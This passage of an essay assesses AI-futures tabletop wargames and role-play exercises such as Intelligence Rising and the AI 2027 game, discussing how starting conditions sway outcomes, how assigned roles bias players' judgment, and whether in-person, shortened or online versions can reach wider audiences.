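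The dice don't cover everything experts dispute. Whatever the roll, AI improves as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, so the exercise leaves out Melanie Mitchell's view that superhuman AI is still distant. Adler also admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be, so a win for the human players may not show that people could beat a real one.

Starting conditions can also strongly affect the outcome. In one session, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international pause. The humans won easily. In another, China was the competent and worried power but had less leverage over other countries, and the AI won easily. Two games prove nothing about the real United States or China, but someone who played only the first might come away far more hopeful than someone who played only the second.

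### Does playing a role help people understand it?

Role-play could help with the hardest part of the dispute, which is seeing why an informed person might disagree. The best evidence for this comes from forecasting. Avin and colleagues describe research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. Both experts and novices did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the parties' positions. When people took on the roles and interacted, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. The likely reason is that the outcome depends on how each side responds to the other, which is hard to work out alone.

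This supports using role-play to study a race between companies. A player who is sure she would pause a dangerous project may find that she doesn't once a rival is about to overtake her. *Artificial* dramatises the same pressure, but in role-play the player feels it herself. Green and colleagues could check their players' decisions against what really happened, but nobody can do that for a conflict over superintelligence. There is also no real case to show whether a person playing the AI behaves as a superintelligence would.

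Players can also predict somebody's decision without understanding the reasons for it. They might correctly predict that a chief executive will refuse to pause, but assume the reason is greed when the executive shares LeCun's confidence in gradual testing.

Other experiments suggest that a role can distort a player's judgment. Babcock and colleagues, whom Avin and colleagues also cite, found that people interpreted the same briefing differently depending on the role they had been given. Cyert, March and Starbuck found that people with identical data made significantly different forecasts when they had different roles.

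This bias could be useful to someone trying to understand an opponent. A pessimist who has to play LeCun would probably start noticing evidence for gradual testing that she had overlooked. But a newcomer to the subject has no earlier view to balance the role against, and might go home believing whatever the role required. If she played the AI safety community, for example, she would spend the afternoon arguing for alarm. Having players swap roles halfway through should help, though it would lengthen an already long game.

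The roles in *Intelligence Rising* are a bigger obstacle. Players act as presidents, ministers and chief executives, who disagree mainly because their interests conflict. Experts such as LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky would disagree even if they wanted the same thing, because they have different expectations of how AI will behave. *Debatable* could cover that dispute if someone wrote cards for it. None of the experiments that Avin and colleagues describe tested whether players could explain an opponent's argument better afterwards.

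### Who gets to play?

Tabletop exercises mostly reach people who already know about AI or have some power over it. Avin and colleagues found *Intelligence Rising* more useful when players arrived with background knowledge. *AGI development role playing game* describes a home-made version for 8 to 20 people and says players should already understand the basics of AI development and its risks. The organisers of *AGI Animals Wargame*, an adaptation of the *AI 2027* exercise, chose players partly for their potential influence on the animal movement.

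Some organisers try to reach even more influential people. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes *The Endgame*, a role-play for about 40 people whose creator was preparing to present it to AI executives. In the "Day After AGI" exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants simulate a committee of the National Security Council and recommend how the US government should respond to a crisis.

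A game can succeed with a small audience. Ronald Reagan's question after watching *WarGames* led to a policy directive, and one official who has rehearsed an AI crisis might matter more than a million people who have watched one. An exercise for officials also lets them question specialists on the spot, but it does very little for the public.

Time and staff are the main constraints. Axios reports that *Intelligence Rising* takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, said that attempts to shorten it further don't work. If all 43 games had had 12 players, they would have reached 516 people in just under four years. At that rate, reaching a million people would take more than 7,000 years. *Universal Paperclips* has reached two million people, although most of them probably never discussed it with an expert.

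A shorter exercise may be good enough for many people. One player who tried both a 90-minute game and an AI Futures session of more than six hours guessed that the two had taught about the same amount. This is one person's impression, and the longer session may have made the shorter one easier to follow.

Several developers have tried to remove the need to gather a group in person. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* lists five versions of the game, including an online one and an educational board game, but its creators told Axios that they find playing in person more instructive. *Rehearsing the future* presents a free single-player exercise in which AI runs a simulated crisis over election misinformation. Its makers wanted to give more people access to a format that is usually expensive and limited to elite groups.

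The AI Futures Project has the most ambitious plan, an online wargame that could eventually reach millions of people. It looks for a developer to build it in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. Language models could play the other characters, so the game wouldn't need a facilitator. Many more people could then play, but they would no longer share a table with people who know things the game's designers don't. In the Groningen students' *Debatable*, by contrast, anybody can object to a bad argument as soon as they hear it.

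A language model that runs the game would also need assumptions about what is likely to happen. Human facilitators have different views, so the same plan may succeed with one group and fail with another. Millions of players using the same model might keep getting similar rulings. Kauk found that even different models gave estimates of AI risk that were much more similar than researchers' estimates. An online game could therefore teach a very large audience that the future of AI is more predictable than experts think, unless its designers varied the assumptions and told players they had.
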